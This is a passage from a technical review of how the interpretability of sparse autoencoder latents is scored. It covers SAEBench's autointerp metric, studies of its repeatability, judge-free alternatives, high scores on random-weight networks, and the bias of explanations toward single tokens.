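Earlier circuit studies compared autoencoder latents with the coordinates of an MLP layer's output. These coordinates are not neurons and, like the residual-stream entries in the Pythia study, have no non-linear function of their own. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. Better estimates of each unit's influence closed the remaining gap with autoencoders, and about 200 neurons then reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly.

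The result shows that a behaviour can depend on few neurons even when many more are active. A neuron may be non-zero on half of all tokens but affect the output on only a few, so L0 and firing rate can overstate how often neurons matter to it. The result does not show that the neurons have short descriptions. In a second experiment, the team found 257 neurons that influenced the model's answer to a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. A system had generated 20 candidate descriptions per neuron and used a specially trained simulator to choose among them. Changing the activation of one of these 23 neurons made the model name the state instead of its capital on most of 50 similar questions.

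At least some Llama neurons are thus easier to describe than their near-chance detection scores suggest. The two results do not contradict each other, because the 23 neurons were far from a random selection and came from the chat version of the model. The two studies also differ in how they treat negative activations. Thirteen of the 23 neurons are labelled with a minus sign, for activations below zero. If EleutherAI chose the "most active" neurons by largest positive value, its comparison would have missed these negative activations.

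Arora and colleagues argue that every new dictionary method should be compared with neurons, and object that some studies include only neurons whose activations are cut off at a threshold. The cut-off removes activity that may be needed to reproduce the model's behaviour, and it may also make a neuron seem easier to interpret than it is. Korznikov and colleagues cite Anthropic's earlier work on an activation function meant to make neurons sparser, which warned that reducing a neuron's activity can hide its other meanings without removing them.

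### Whether to match neurons and latents for sparsity

Rare firing may be part of what makes a unit interpretable. Most single concepts that a reader would recognise, such as zinc-binding sites or days of the week, occur on a small share of tokens, so a unit that responds to just one of them fires rarely. If dictionary learning helps because it produces such units, then matching for firing rate removes the improvement that researchers want to measure. Similarly, a trial of a drug that prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure would miss the benefit if it compared only patients with the same blood pressure.

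Firing rate is a bias if it changes the score without changing how well anyone understands the unit. For example, easy passages on which the unit doesn't fire raise the scores of rarely firing units even if their explanations are vague, and there is no reason to credit the dictionary for that increase.

The results so far suggest that rare firing alone does not produce high scores. The untrained autoencoder in EleutherAI's comparison had sparse latents and scored about 0.55. Keeping fewer neurons per token raised median fuzzing scores by 0.03 in Gemma and 0.01 in Llama. In the earlier Pythia study, giving random directions a negative offset did not noticeably raise their scores.

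Training a model to have sparse neurons made a much larger difference. Korznikov and colleagues scored 100 neurons from each of several models, using 20 passages per neuron, with the neuron silent on half of them. Neurons in the sparse model, each active on about one token in 1,000, averaged 0.866, compared with 0.667 in an ordinary model with equally wide layers and 0.605 in a narrower one that predicted text equally well. The sparse model's 95% confidence interval, 0.82 to 0.91, does not overlap with those of the other two. The team also inspected 20 of the sparse model's neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story.

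These were ordinary MLP neurons except for the limit on how many could be active, so neurons can score as high as latents if training forces them to specialise. Discarding activations after training does not have the same effect, presumably because the directions already mix several meanings. However, the experiment did not fully separate the effect of specialisation from that of easier test passages. The team could have done so by scoring the ordinary model's neurons after keeping only the eight most active per token. The model and its training text were also very simple, and larger models may need to represent many more concepts than they have neurons.

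Whether researchers should match firing rates depends on the claim they are testing. They should leave the rates alone if they want to know which units are easier to describe as they stand. But to show that a dictionary's directions are better than those of the neurons, they need neurons that fire about as often as the latents. Keeping the same number active per token doesn't ensure this when there are many more latents than neurons. In either case, they can reduce the bias toward rare latents by choosing non-activating passages that resemble the activating ones. A vague explanation of a rare latent will then fail, and the latent keeps the sparsity that may have made it interpretable.

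## SAEBench: the score as a benchmark of autoencoder designs

Researchers can compare two autoencoder designs with the same number of latents and a similar L0, as they did with transcoders and autoencoders. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared seven designs this way, scoring more than 200 autoencoders on eight metrics, including the autointerp score. Their suite became the usual way to evaluate a new design. David Chanin, who co-wrote *SAEBench*, later tested its metrics in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) and found the autointerp score fairly repeatable but too noisy to separate similar designs with much confidence.

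Before SAEBench, researchers mostly judged new designs by how well they reconstructed activations at a given L0. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited latents could reconstruct activations perfectly with an L0 of 1 by giving every activation vector its own latent. Such latents would reveal nothing about how the model represents concepts. SAEBench therefore measures several other properties too.

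| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activations |
| Autointerp | How well a judge can predict from an explanation where a latent fires |
| Sparse probing | How well one latent, or a few, can identify a known concept such as a language or profession |
| Absorption | How often a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one has taken over |
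| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can change one fact about a city or person without changing others |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting a few latents stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue, such as gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting the latents for one class harms only that class's classifier |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes hazardous biology knowledge but leaves other knowledge intact |

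### How SAEBench computes the autointerp score

The program runs the language model over 2 million tokens of the Pile, in sequences of 128 tokens, and picks 1,000 latents at random, leaving out dead ones. For each latent, GPT-4o mini reads activating passages with the active tokens marked and writes an explanation. The program chooses some of these passages because they have the highest activations and samples the rest with probability proportional to their activation, which SAEBench calls importance weighting.

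The test uses 14 other passages in random order: two with top activations, two importance-weighted and ten random. GPT-4o mini receives the explanation and lists the passages in which it predicts the latent will fire. The latent's score is the share of the 14 passages that GPT-4o mini classifies correctly, and the autoencoder's score is the average over the 1,000 latents.

This is a form of detection scoring, but it uses plain accuracy on groups of unequal size. If the latent is silent in all ten random passages, its score is

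$$\frac{4h+10s}{14},$$

where $h$ is the share of activating passages that the judge recognises and $s$ is the share of silent ones that it rejects. A judge that always answered "none" would score 10/14, or 0.71, so the useful part of the scale runs from about 0.71 to 1. An average of 0.84 could mean that the judge rejects every silent passage but recognises only 44% of the activating ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.72. It could also mean that the judge recognises every activating passage and rejects 78% of the silent ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.89.

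The activating passages also over-represent strong activations. If 90% of a latent's activations have strength 1 and 10% have strength 10, an importance-weighted draw picks a strong one 53% of the time. Counting the two top passages, about three of the four activating passages then show strong activations. The test therefore depends little on weak activations, even though most of the latent's activations are weak.

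### The seven designs

All seven designs encode activations into latents and decode them back, but they differ in how they keep most latents at zero or in what the dictionary is trained to reconstruct.

- **Standard (ReLU)** autoencoders use the L1 penalty described earlier.
- **TopK** uses the rule from the transcoder study, with $k$ latents active on each token.
- **BatchTopK** keeps the $k\times B$ largest across a batch of $B$ tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others.
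- **JumpReLU** learns a threshold for each latent and sets any activation below it to zero.
- **Gated** autoencoders use one calculation to decide whether a latent is active and another to set its strength.
- **P-anneal** gradually changes the L1 penalty during training so that it comes closer to counting active latents.
- **Matryoshka** autoencoders train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

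In a Matryoshka autoencoder, the first few thousand latents have to reconstruct the activations without help from the rest. The reconstruction loss is a sum over several dictionary sizes $m$,

$$\sum_{m}\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{1:m}\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. This encourages the early latents to learn general concepts and the later ones to add detail.

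The design is meant to reduce absorption, which ordinary sparsity training encourages. For example, one latent might stand for words beginning with S and another for the word "short". Both should fire on "short", but the dictionary can use one fewer active latent if the "short" latent also carries the information about the first letter. The general latent then fires on words beginning with S except "short" and perhaps a few other words that have their own latents.

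Karvonen and colleagues trained each design on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0 targets from 20 to 640. They used the same 500 million tokens in the same order for every autoencoder.

### Results by design, width and L0

With 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka autoencoders did best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP, especially at L0 values between 40 and 200. Standard autoencoders did worse than the others on absorption, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and loss recovered. Neither group of metrics includes the autointerp score. Karvonen and colleagues note that automated interpretability had also often failed to separate designs in earlier work. Anthropic, for example, had found that most newer designs performed about equally well, though better than the standard one.

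Width had a clearer effect. Autointerp scores generally rose in every design as the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents. They also rose in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of JumpReLU autoencoders, as the dictionaries grew from 16,000 to a million. But absorption got worse with width in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka. SCR also got worse in most designs, even when the team accounted for a fixed number of deleted latents being a smaller share of a larger dictionary.

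Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting explains much of this disagreement. A wider dictionary may replace one latent for mathematics with separate latents for algebra and geometry. Each is easier to describe, but removing the concept of mathematics now requires finding them all. Easier test passages may also contribute to the higher autointerp score, since latents in a wider dictionary fire less often at the same L0.

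Absorption has little effect on the autointerp score because of how the test samples passages. A latent for words beginning with S that misses 5% of them still fires on many other S words, and all four activating passages come from these. The explanation "words beginning with S" will then look correct unless one of the ten random passages contains a missed word and no word that the latent fires on. The "short" latent is also unlikely to lower the score, because it is very easy to explain.

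L0 also changed the ranking. Lower values often helped interpretability, while RAVEL and TPP scores were better at values above 400. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise and recommend training any new design at several L0 values. Otherwise, it could appear more interpretable than a rival only because it is sparser.

The suite also compares Gemma Scope latents with neurons, PCA components and residual-stream entries, and the latents scored much higher. They again have the advantage of firing less often, since a PCA component is active on almost every token.

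### How repeatable the score is

Chanin ran the metrics five times on the same Gemma Scope autoencoder, which has 65,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random seed. The autointerp scores had a mean of 0.839 and a standard deviation $s$ of 0.004. For two autoencoders with one run each, the smallest difference that is significant at the 5% level is

$$t_{0.025,\,4}\;s\sqrt{2}\approx 2.78\times 1.41\times 0.004\approx 0.016 .$$

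The factor $\sqrt{2}$ accounts for noise in both scores. The value 2.78 comes from the $t$ distribution with four degrees of freedom and is higher than the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$. Averaging three runs per autoencoder would lower the threshold to about 0.009.

By this standard, some of the effect of width is measurable. The Gemma Scope autoencoder with 16,000 latents for the same layer averaged 0.820, 0.019 less than the larger one. Part of the noise comes from which latents each run picks, since using the same 1,000 latents every time lowered the standard deviation for the larger autoencoder to 0.002. Changing the seed did not change the corpus, the prompts or the judge, so the threshold does not account for differences in those.

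The score's standard deviation of 0.004 is 0.5% of its mean, compared with 4.4% for SCR at its usual setting and 39% for TPP. These percentages overstate the score's relative precision because an autoencoder with random weights already scores about 0.7. In a smaller test with 200 latents, Chanin adjusted a random-weight autoencoder to have the same L0 as a trained one. It scored 0.694, and the trained one scored 0.790. A threshold of 0.016 is about a sixth of that gap.

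The same test included an autoencoder whose decoder directions Chanin had shuffled, so that each latent added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. It also scored 0.790, because the autointerp score depends only on when latents fire, which the encoder determines. The score therefore does not measure whether the dictionary's directions are the right ones for reconstructing activations or editing the model.

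### Whether the score can separate designs

Chanin next trained four autoencoders, one BatchTopK and one Matryoshka at each of $k = 50$ and $k = 100$, and scored them at 28 points during training. The autointerp score rose as training went on, as a measure of quality should. To see how well each metric separated the four autoencoders, Chanin divided the standard deviation of their average scores by the typical fluctuation between checkpoints of one autoencoder. The ratio was 14.2 for reconstruction error, 5.4 to 6.6 for the best version of sparse probing (which uses 113 datasets), and only 1.8 for the autointerp score. According to Chanin, when the ratio is below 2, picking a winner from one checkpoint is roughly a coin flip.

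Researchers usually compare designs that are more alike than these. For a harder test, Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants that differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes each training step used, from one to four. Each variant had three training runs from different random starts, and each run had nine usable checkpoints. The variance in a metric's scores then has three parts: differences between variants, between runs of one variant, and between checkpoints of one run. The share due to the variants is

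$$\frac{V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{variant}}+V_{\text{run}}+V_{\text{checkpoint}}} .$$

In simulations with pure noise, this share exceeded 0.10 about 2% of the time and 0.20 less than 0.1% of the time, so Chanin took a share above 0.20 as reliable evidence of a difference between variants. Only seven of 34 metrics reached that threshold. They were four measures mostly of reconstruction, two settings of the larger sparse-probing test and RAVEL's main score. The autointerp score had a share of 0.16, which Chanin counts as weak evidence. Differences between runs accounted for another 0.11, and differences between checkpoints for 0.72. The best variant was not the same in all three sets of runs, although the sets' rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.67, higher than for most of the metrics.

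Given this result, a researcher who trains each variant once has little reason to trust the order of their autointerp scores. A low share does not prove that the metric is flawed, because the four variants may be about equally interpretable. The checkpoint part also includes real improvement during training, which lowers the share for any metric that improves.

### No ground truth for explanations

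A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. To test for this, Chanin used synthetic activations built from 16,384 known directions, which made it possible to check how well each autoencoder had recovered them. Chanin had to leave out the autointerp score because the directions are random vectors with no meaning for an explainer to describe. The test also left out RAVEL, which needs a real language model to edit.

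Results for other metrics show why such a check matters. On SCR at its usual setting, a perfect dictionary made from the true directions scored lower than 11 of 35 trained autoencoders. TPP scores had almost no correlation with how well the autoencoders had recovered the directions. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both metrics, which are two of the five on which Matryoshka autoencoders led in SAEBench. Chanin would still report the autointerp score by default, but its validity as a measure of autoencoder quality is untested.

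### A current use: C²R

Papers on new designs now often report an autointerp score to show that the design has not made latents harder to understand. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a training penalty meant to reduce splitting and absorption. The penalty is higher when latents with similar decoder directions share one concept. Suppose a concept appears at strength 1 in two samples. If one latent fires on both, the penalty uses the length of its activation vector across the batch, $\sqrt{1^2+1^2}\approx 1.41$. If two latents fire on one sample each, their lengths add up to 2. An ordinary L1 penalty would be 2 in both cases, so it does not favor using one latent.

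Jin and colleagues trained autoencoders with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and scored 128 latents from each. The table gives averages from five training runs, with 95% confidence intervals. OrtSAE is another design that discourages latents from having similar directions. In the table, C²R means BatchTopK with the new penalty.

| Design | Autointerp score | Absorption (lower is better) |
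|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.931 ± 0.010 | 0.191 ± 0.024 |
| Matryoshka | 0.931 ± 0.012 | 0.036 ± 0.007 |
| OrtSAE | 0.930 ± 0.008 | 0.082 ± 0.020 |
| C²R | 0.931 ± 0.005 | 0.066 ± 0.019 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that their penalty does not significantly affect interpretability, and the five runs support this well. The table also confirms that the score hardly responds to absorption, since BatchTopK and Matryoshka had the same autointerp scores even though absorption was five times as high in BatchTopK.

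Results from single runs were less stable. In one comparison, TopK scored 0.876 and BatchTopK 0.921, and adding the penalty to TopK raised its score to 0.923. But TopK scored 0.920 after training on twice as much text, and in layer 20 TopK and BatchTopK both scored about 0.93. The 0.876 may have come from an unlucky selection of latents. If the noise shrinks with the square root of the number of latents, Chanin's threshold of 0.016 for 1,000 latents becomes about 0.045 for 128, the same as the gap between TopK and BatchTopK in the first comparison.

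The team checked its judge, GPT-5-mini, in two ways. First, three human annotators repeated the explaining and predicting for 30 latents, making 450 predictions each. They agreed with GPT-5-mini on 97.3% of the predictions, and their scores for latents correlated with the model's at 0.74 on average. The agreement rate looks stronger than the correlation partly because agreement is easy on passages unrelated to the explanation. Second, the stronger GPT-5 rescored every design. Its scores correlated with those of GPT-5-mini at 0.81 to 0.94, and it ranked the designs in the same order.

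These checks make it unlikely that the null result depends on a peculiarity of GPT-5-mini, but they do not rule out an unlucky selection of latents. GPT-5 also gave TopK a low score, 0.874, which would be expected if the selected latents were harder to explain than most.

Another experiment shows why the score needs to be read alongside reconstruction. When Jin and colleagues applied the penalty to latents regardless of whether their directions were similar, the autointerp score rose from 0.924 to 0.987, the highest in the paper, but their measure of how well the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions fell from 0.963 to 0.844. Choosing a design by autointerp score alone would have meant picking the version that damaged the reconstruction most. Whether a higher score makes latents more useful for other tasks is a separate question.

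### CE-Bench: scoring without a judge

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a proprietary judge makes their scores harder to reproduce. Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, propose a benchmark that needs no language model as judge and no written explanations. GPT-4.1 wrote 5,000 pairs of stories for it, covering 1,000 subjects. The stories in each pair share a subject but differ sharply in perspective or context. Gulko and colleagues argue that if the latents are interpretable, some should respond very differently to the two stories, and some should respond much more to this subject than to others.

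For each pair, the benchmark averages every latent's activation over each story, giving two lists of numbers, $V_1$ and $V_2$. After rescaling, it finds the latent with the largest difference $|V_1-V_2|$ and the latent whose sum $V_1+V_2$ is furthest from its average over all pairs. The final score is the sum of these two maxima minus a penalty for dense activity.

On 48 autoencoders with existing SAEBench autointerp scores, the two maxima alone had a Spearman correlation of 0.55 with those scores, and adding the penalty raised it to 0.71. Gulko and colleagues chose the penalty's weight to maximise agreement with SAEBench, so the correlation may be lower on autoencoders not used to choose it. They also left out Matryoshka autoencoders because they had no reference scores for them. The improvement from the penalty suggests that SAEBench's autointerp ranking partly reflects how sparse the autoencoders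 are.

CE-Bench takes little compute and is repeatable, but its score measures a different property from SAEBench's average. Each maximum depends on a single latent, so a dictionary could do well even if most of its latents were uninterpretable. Wider dictionaries may have scored higher partly because they have more latents, any of which could produce an extreme value. Gulko and colleagues also treat SAEBench's scores as the ground truth, so close agreement between the two benchmarks cannot show that either measures interpretability correctly.

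## High scores on networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that latents from language models with random weights often scored about as well as latents from trained ones. A high autointerp score therefore does not by itself show that a network has learned anything. The random models' latents seem to score well largely because even a random network carries information about which token it is processing, and latents for single tokens are easy to explain and score.

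### Pythia with randomised weights

The team trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, with 32 latents active on each token. The team compared five versions of each model. Embeddings are the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input.

| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
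|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Randomised, including embeddings | Random | Random |
| Randomised, excluding embeddings | Trained | Random |
| Noise control | A new random vector each time a token appears | Trained |

The two randomised versions use new weights drawn with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix. In the noise control, a word such as "papers" enters the network as a different vector each time it appears, so no latent can learn to respond to it.

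Llama 3.1 70B explained and scored 100 latents from each autoencoder. The paper plots the results without listing averages. On Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing AUCs of the trained model overlapped with those of the three random versions, while the noise control was near chance. On the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained versions, and the gap was smaller for larger models.

An overlap between averages of 100 latents does not rule out a small difference. The middle half of EleutherAI's fuzzing scores for the larger Gemma dictionary spanned 0.19, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.14. If the Pythia scores vary as much, the 95% margin on the difference between two averages is

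$$1.96\times 0.14\times\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{100}}\approx 0.04 .$$

The result held when the team trained the autoencoders for Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M on ten times as much text. On Pythia-1B, the team also trained autoencoders with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four latents active per token. These reconstructed the activations clearly worse but had similar explanation scores, which suggests that the score may change little when the dictionary is poor.

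Heap and colleagues suggest that scores rise with model size because latents in larger dictionaries are more specific. Vocabulary size may also matter. Pythia's tokenizer has about 50,000 tokens, and the dictionaries range from 32,768 latents for the smallest model to 262,144 for the largest, so only the larger ones have room for a latent per token. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the ranking of the versions on Pythia-160M stayed the same when the team made the dictionary four times smaller or twice as large.

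### How many tokens a latent responds to

The team expected latents from random networks to be simpler, so they measured how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens. In the passages that activate a latent most, let $p_v$ be the share of its total activation that falls on token $v$. The entropy is

$$H=-\sum_v p_v\ln p_v .$$

If all the activation falls on "papers", the entropy is 0. If it is spread evenly over four tokens, the entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39.

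Average entropy increased from layer to layer in the trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random versions, it was generally lower and did not increase this way. The noise control had high entropy throughout.

Individual latents distinguish the trained network from the random ones better than the average score does. In the random versions of Pythia-6.9B, latents with higher entropy tended to have lower scores. The correlation was weaker in the trained model because some latents had both high entropy and high scores. These latents respond to many different tokens that fit a single description. Heap and colleagues take them as a sign of what training adds.

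The paper shows nine randomly sampled latents from the random versions of Pythia-6.9B. In the three passages that activate each latent most strongly, it activates on the same token, such as "trainers", "papers" or "Stark". The explanations are often less clear than this pattern. The explanation for "Stark" describes nouns for people or entities with authority over something, and the one for "Christian" mentions proper nouns and words related to religion or technology. A vague explanation can still score well if it covers the token. The explanation for "trainers" includes people who train others, so a scorer would probably accept the word when it is marked, even in an advertisement for running shoes.

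A latent can have low entropy and still depend on context. A latent that fires on "the" only in mathematical writing has an entropy of 0, just like one that fires on every "the". The measure also uses only the passages that activate the latent most strongly, so it misses other tokens that activate it weakly.

### Preserved or amplified structure

Heap and colleagues offer two accounts of why a random network would give an autoencoder anything to find. In the first, the input is already sparse and the network preserves its structure. Suppose that an input vector is $\mathbf{x}=D\mathbf{z}+\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ is a list of features, mostly near zero, the columns of $D$ are their directions, and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ is a little noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

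$$W\mathbf{x}=(WD)\,\mathbf{z}+W\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}.$$

The features have new directions, but $\mathbf{z}$ is still as sparse, so an autoencoder can look for the same features along the new directions. Real networks also contain non-linear steps, but in a toy example with three features in two dimensions, the structure was still visible after the data passed through a small random network with a ReLU.

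The second explanation is that random networks make their activations sparser than the input. To test this, the team generated one dataset from 512 known directions in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and another of Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread. Autoencoders reconstructed the structured data with much sparser activity than they needed for the noise. The difference was much smaller after both datasets passed through a small random network, which suggests that such networks produce fairly sparse outputs whatever the input. Word vectors from GloVe, an older method for representing words, also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random network.

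The team does not determine which account matters more in random transformers. But amplification alone cannot produce high explanation scores, because any sparse structure that a network creates from noise is unrelated to the text, so no description of the text can predict it. This is why the noise control scored near chance. Amplification could still help an autoencoder separate tokens that already have distinct embeddings.

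### Anthropic's shuffled weights

Bricken and colleagues ran a similar check in 2023 by shuffling the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer model. The shuffled model had a higher median simulation score, largely because of latents that respond to a single token.

The scores of the shuffled model's latents formed two clusters. The team classified a latent as single-token if the same token had the largest activation in all 20 passages from its top interval. The shuffled model had more single-token latents than the trained one, for tokens such as "span", "file" and "nature". These latents fired only on their token, even at their weakest activations. The shuffled model's other latents fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as LaTeX or code, and the team could not find interpretations that made much sense. They scored about as low as the polysemantic neurons,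 and lower than the trained model's latents that were not single-token.

A network can therefore score higher overall without having better latents of either kind. Suppose 60% of a random network's latents are single-token, with an average score of 0.9, and the rest average 0.2. The overall average is 0.62. In the trained network, only 20% are single-token, again averaging 0.9, and the rest average 0.5. The overall average is 0.58, although the trained network's other latents score much higher.

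Two of Anthropic's other comparisons favoured the trained model. Jermyn rated the trained model's latents higher, partly because the rubric included output effects. In the test of predicted output tokens, median accuracy was 74% for the trained model and 50%, which is chance, for the shuffled one. Heap and colleagues cite Anthropic's study as a case in which autointerp scores distinguished random from trained models, which is true of the output test but not of the simulation score.

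### Random dictionaries on a trained network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the dictionary instead. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, along with three restricted versions:

- With a frozen decoder, each latent adds a fixed random direction to the reconstruction.
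- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- With a frozen encoder, each latent reads a fixed random direction, and training sets only its threshold and its decoder direction.

GPT-4o mini explained 200 latents from each kind of autoencoder using the passages that activated them most strongly, then classified 50 passages that activated each latent and 50 that did not. With BatchTopK, average accuracy was 0.90 for the ordinary autoencoder and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. A gap of 0.02 from a single run could be due to chance. The soft-frozen version scored 0.73 on RAVEL, compared with 0.72 for the ordinary one, and explained 79% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85%. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current metrics are not enough to show that an autoencoder has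 learned meaningful features.

For the explanation score, the soft-frozen decoder is a weak test, because the score depends only on the encoder, which was free to learn. The decoder could learn a good deal too. If $\mathbf{r}$ is a latent's random starting direction and $\mathbf{t}$ is a useful direction at right angles to it, the constraint allows

$$\mathbf{w}=0.8\,\mathbf{r}+0.6\,\mathbf{t},$$

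which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $\mathbf{t}$. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The paper calculates that a soft-frozen direction has almost no chance of matching an arbitrary feature at 0.8, but a latent can be useful well below that.

The frozen encoder is the more relevant test because it fixes the direction that each latent responds to. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, on a test where guessing gives 0.5. The latents of EleutherAI's untrained autoencoder also scored low, only slightly above chance. High scores thus seem to require a dictionary that has learned to pick out regularities in the activations, but the network that produced those activations can be untrained.

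Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of evaluation, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders. They also tested four autoencoder designs on synthetic activations built from 3,200 known directions, some much more frequent than others. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, mainly the most frequent ones. Good reconstruction therefore cannot make up for what the explanation score fails to measure.

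### Why explanations tend to name tokens

Several steps in the usual pipeline favour token-level latents. Many pipelines mainly show the explainer the passages that activate a latent most, and these often share a token even when weaker passages do not. The passages are also short: 32 tokens in EleutherAI's pipeline and nine in Anthropic's. For example, a latent might fire on "cell" only in documents about prisons. If the last mention of a prison was 100 tokens earlier, the explainer receives several passages that contain "cell" but no sign that they are about prisons.

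Marking the active tokens draws more attention to individual words. When a latent responds to a broad context, the marks fall on many different words, and the explainer may list them without identifying the context. Parkhamchuk and Payne studied explanation failures in a project for the SPAR research programme. In one example, Delphi, EleutherAI's software for explaining and scoring latents, used 89 words to list days of the week and parts of time ranges. The researchers described the same latent as "temporal information in formal event announcements".

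The scorer's task is also easiest when the explanation names a token. To check for "papers", it only has to look for the word, while checking for "formal event announcements" requires judgement. And because randomly chosen passages where the latent is silent rarely contain the word, the explanation "the word 'papers'" would score well even for a latent that fires on the word only in academic writing.

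Adding passages that contain the same token in other contexts removes this undeserved credit but not the advantage of token-level latents. A latent that fires on every "papers" still scores well on the harder test, while a context-dependent latent now needs a more precise explanation. Anthropic's test included such passages, and the shuffled model still had the higher median.

Parkhamchuk and Payne compared scores with token concentration, the share of a latent's total activation that falls on its most common token. They studied 27 latents from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, with explanations from Delphi, human experts and an AI agent that could run experiments. The table gives average scores as percentages.

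| Token concentration | Latents | Delphi | Agent | Human experts | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | 89.5 | 91.6 | 70.0 | 91.6 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 12 | 87.2 | 83.1 | 70.2 | 89.3 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 | 77.6 | 75.6 | 67.0 | 79.0 |
| Below 0.1 | 5 | 76.2 | 74.2 | 59.5 | 76.7 |

The groups are small, but the best score falls by about 15 points from the most concentrated latents to the least. Latents that fire on many tokens may also be less coherent, which could explain some of the drop.

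The bias could matter most in comparisons between layers or models. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, which covers 3.5 million latents in five models, reports that single-token latents are concentrated in the first layer and become much rarer with scale. In the Pythia study by Cunningham and colleagues, latents outscored other units by the widest margin in the early layers, and token-level latents may account for part of that margin.

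### A dictionary with one latent per token

An imagined dictionary shows how far this could go. Give it one latent for each of the 50,000 tokens in a vocabulary, with

$$f_v(t)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if token } t \text{ is } v,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Each latent's direction is the network's average activation on that latent's token. Exactly one latent is active at a time, so L0 is 1, and the average latent fires on one token in 50,000.

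The explanation of every latent is the name of its token. If the scorer finds the token whenever it appears, the simulation score and the balanced accuracy in detection and fuzzing are all 1. In practice, there would be a few mistakes, because a token such as "lat" is hard to notice inside "latimes" and "the" appears in almost every passage. The average would still be close to perfect.

This dictionary gives no information about how the network computes. Its latents fire on the same tokens for every network that uses the same tokenizer, whether trained or random, and anyone could write all 50,000 explanations without running the network. The latent for "bank" would fire equally on river banks and lenders, so it would not show whether the network distinguishes them. The network affects only the decoder directions, which are not used in the score.

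No one would propose this dictionary, and reconstruction would expose it in any layer where activations depend heavily on context. A smaller shift in the same direction would be harder to notice. The Gemma Scope autoencoder that Chanin tested averaged 0.839 on SAEBench. If a new design replaced one typical latent in ten with a token-level latent that scores 1, the average would rise by

$$0.1\times(1-0.839)\approx 0.016 ,$$

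which is Chanin's threshold for a significant difference between single runs. The new design would seem more interpretable only because it had more latents for individual tokens.

OpenAI's token lookup table would predict every latent in the imagined dictionary perfectly. A benchmark could report how much better an explanation predicts activations than the table does, so that token-level latents would not score higher just because they are easy to predict.

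### Explainers with more evidence

Besides short, marked passages, Anthropic's explainer saw the output tokens that each latent promotes most, which might have made its explanations depend less on tokens. The shuffled model still got the higher simulation score, because that test covers only inputs. The benefit of output information appeared when the test also covered outputs, and the shuffled model dropped to chance.

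Parkhamchuk and Payne gave their agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the tools a human researcher would use. It could inspect promoted tokens, sample weaker activations and increase a latent's activation while the model wrote text. It could also write new sentences to test a hypothesis, including pairs that differed only in the element under test. In one case, it tested whether the word "video" alone activated a latent and found that the latent responded to recorded evidence. In another, Delphi had attributed a latent's activation to the preposition "on", but the agent correctly attributed it to nouns related to television.

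The agent still averaged 81.6% over detection, fuzzing and embedding, below Delphi's 83.8%. The human experts, who had tried to cover weak activations, exceptions and effects on the output, averaged 67.6%. For one latent, Delphi's explanation was "The phrase 'so far'", with a detection score of 97.5%. The human explanation also included "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. The human explanation covers everything that Delphi's does, and the extra phrases are rare in random text, so most of the drop probably came from the scorer misapplying the longer description.

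The same thing happened with explanations of output effects. In an earlier review of 50 latents, Parkhamchuk and Payne had judged 19 of Delphi's explanations inadequate, seven because the latent seemed to be about predicting the next token. A human expert described one such latent as predicting a word related to applications. That description scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. The agent had a tool for changing a latent's activation and could have found such effects with it, but rarely used it. The researchers attribute this to the scoring, which does not reward the results.

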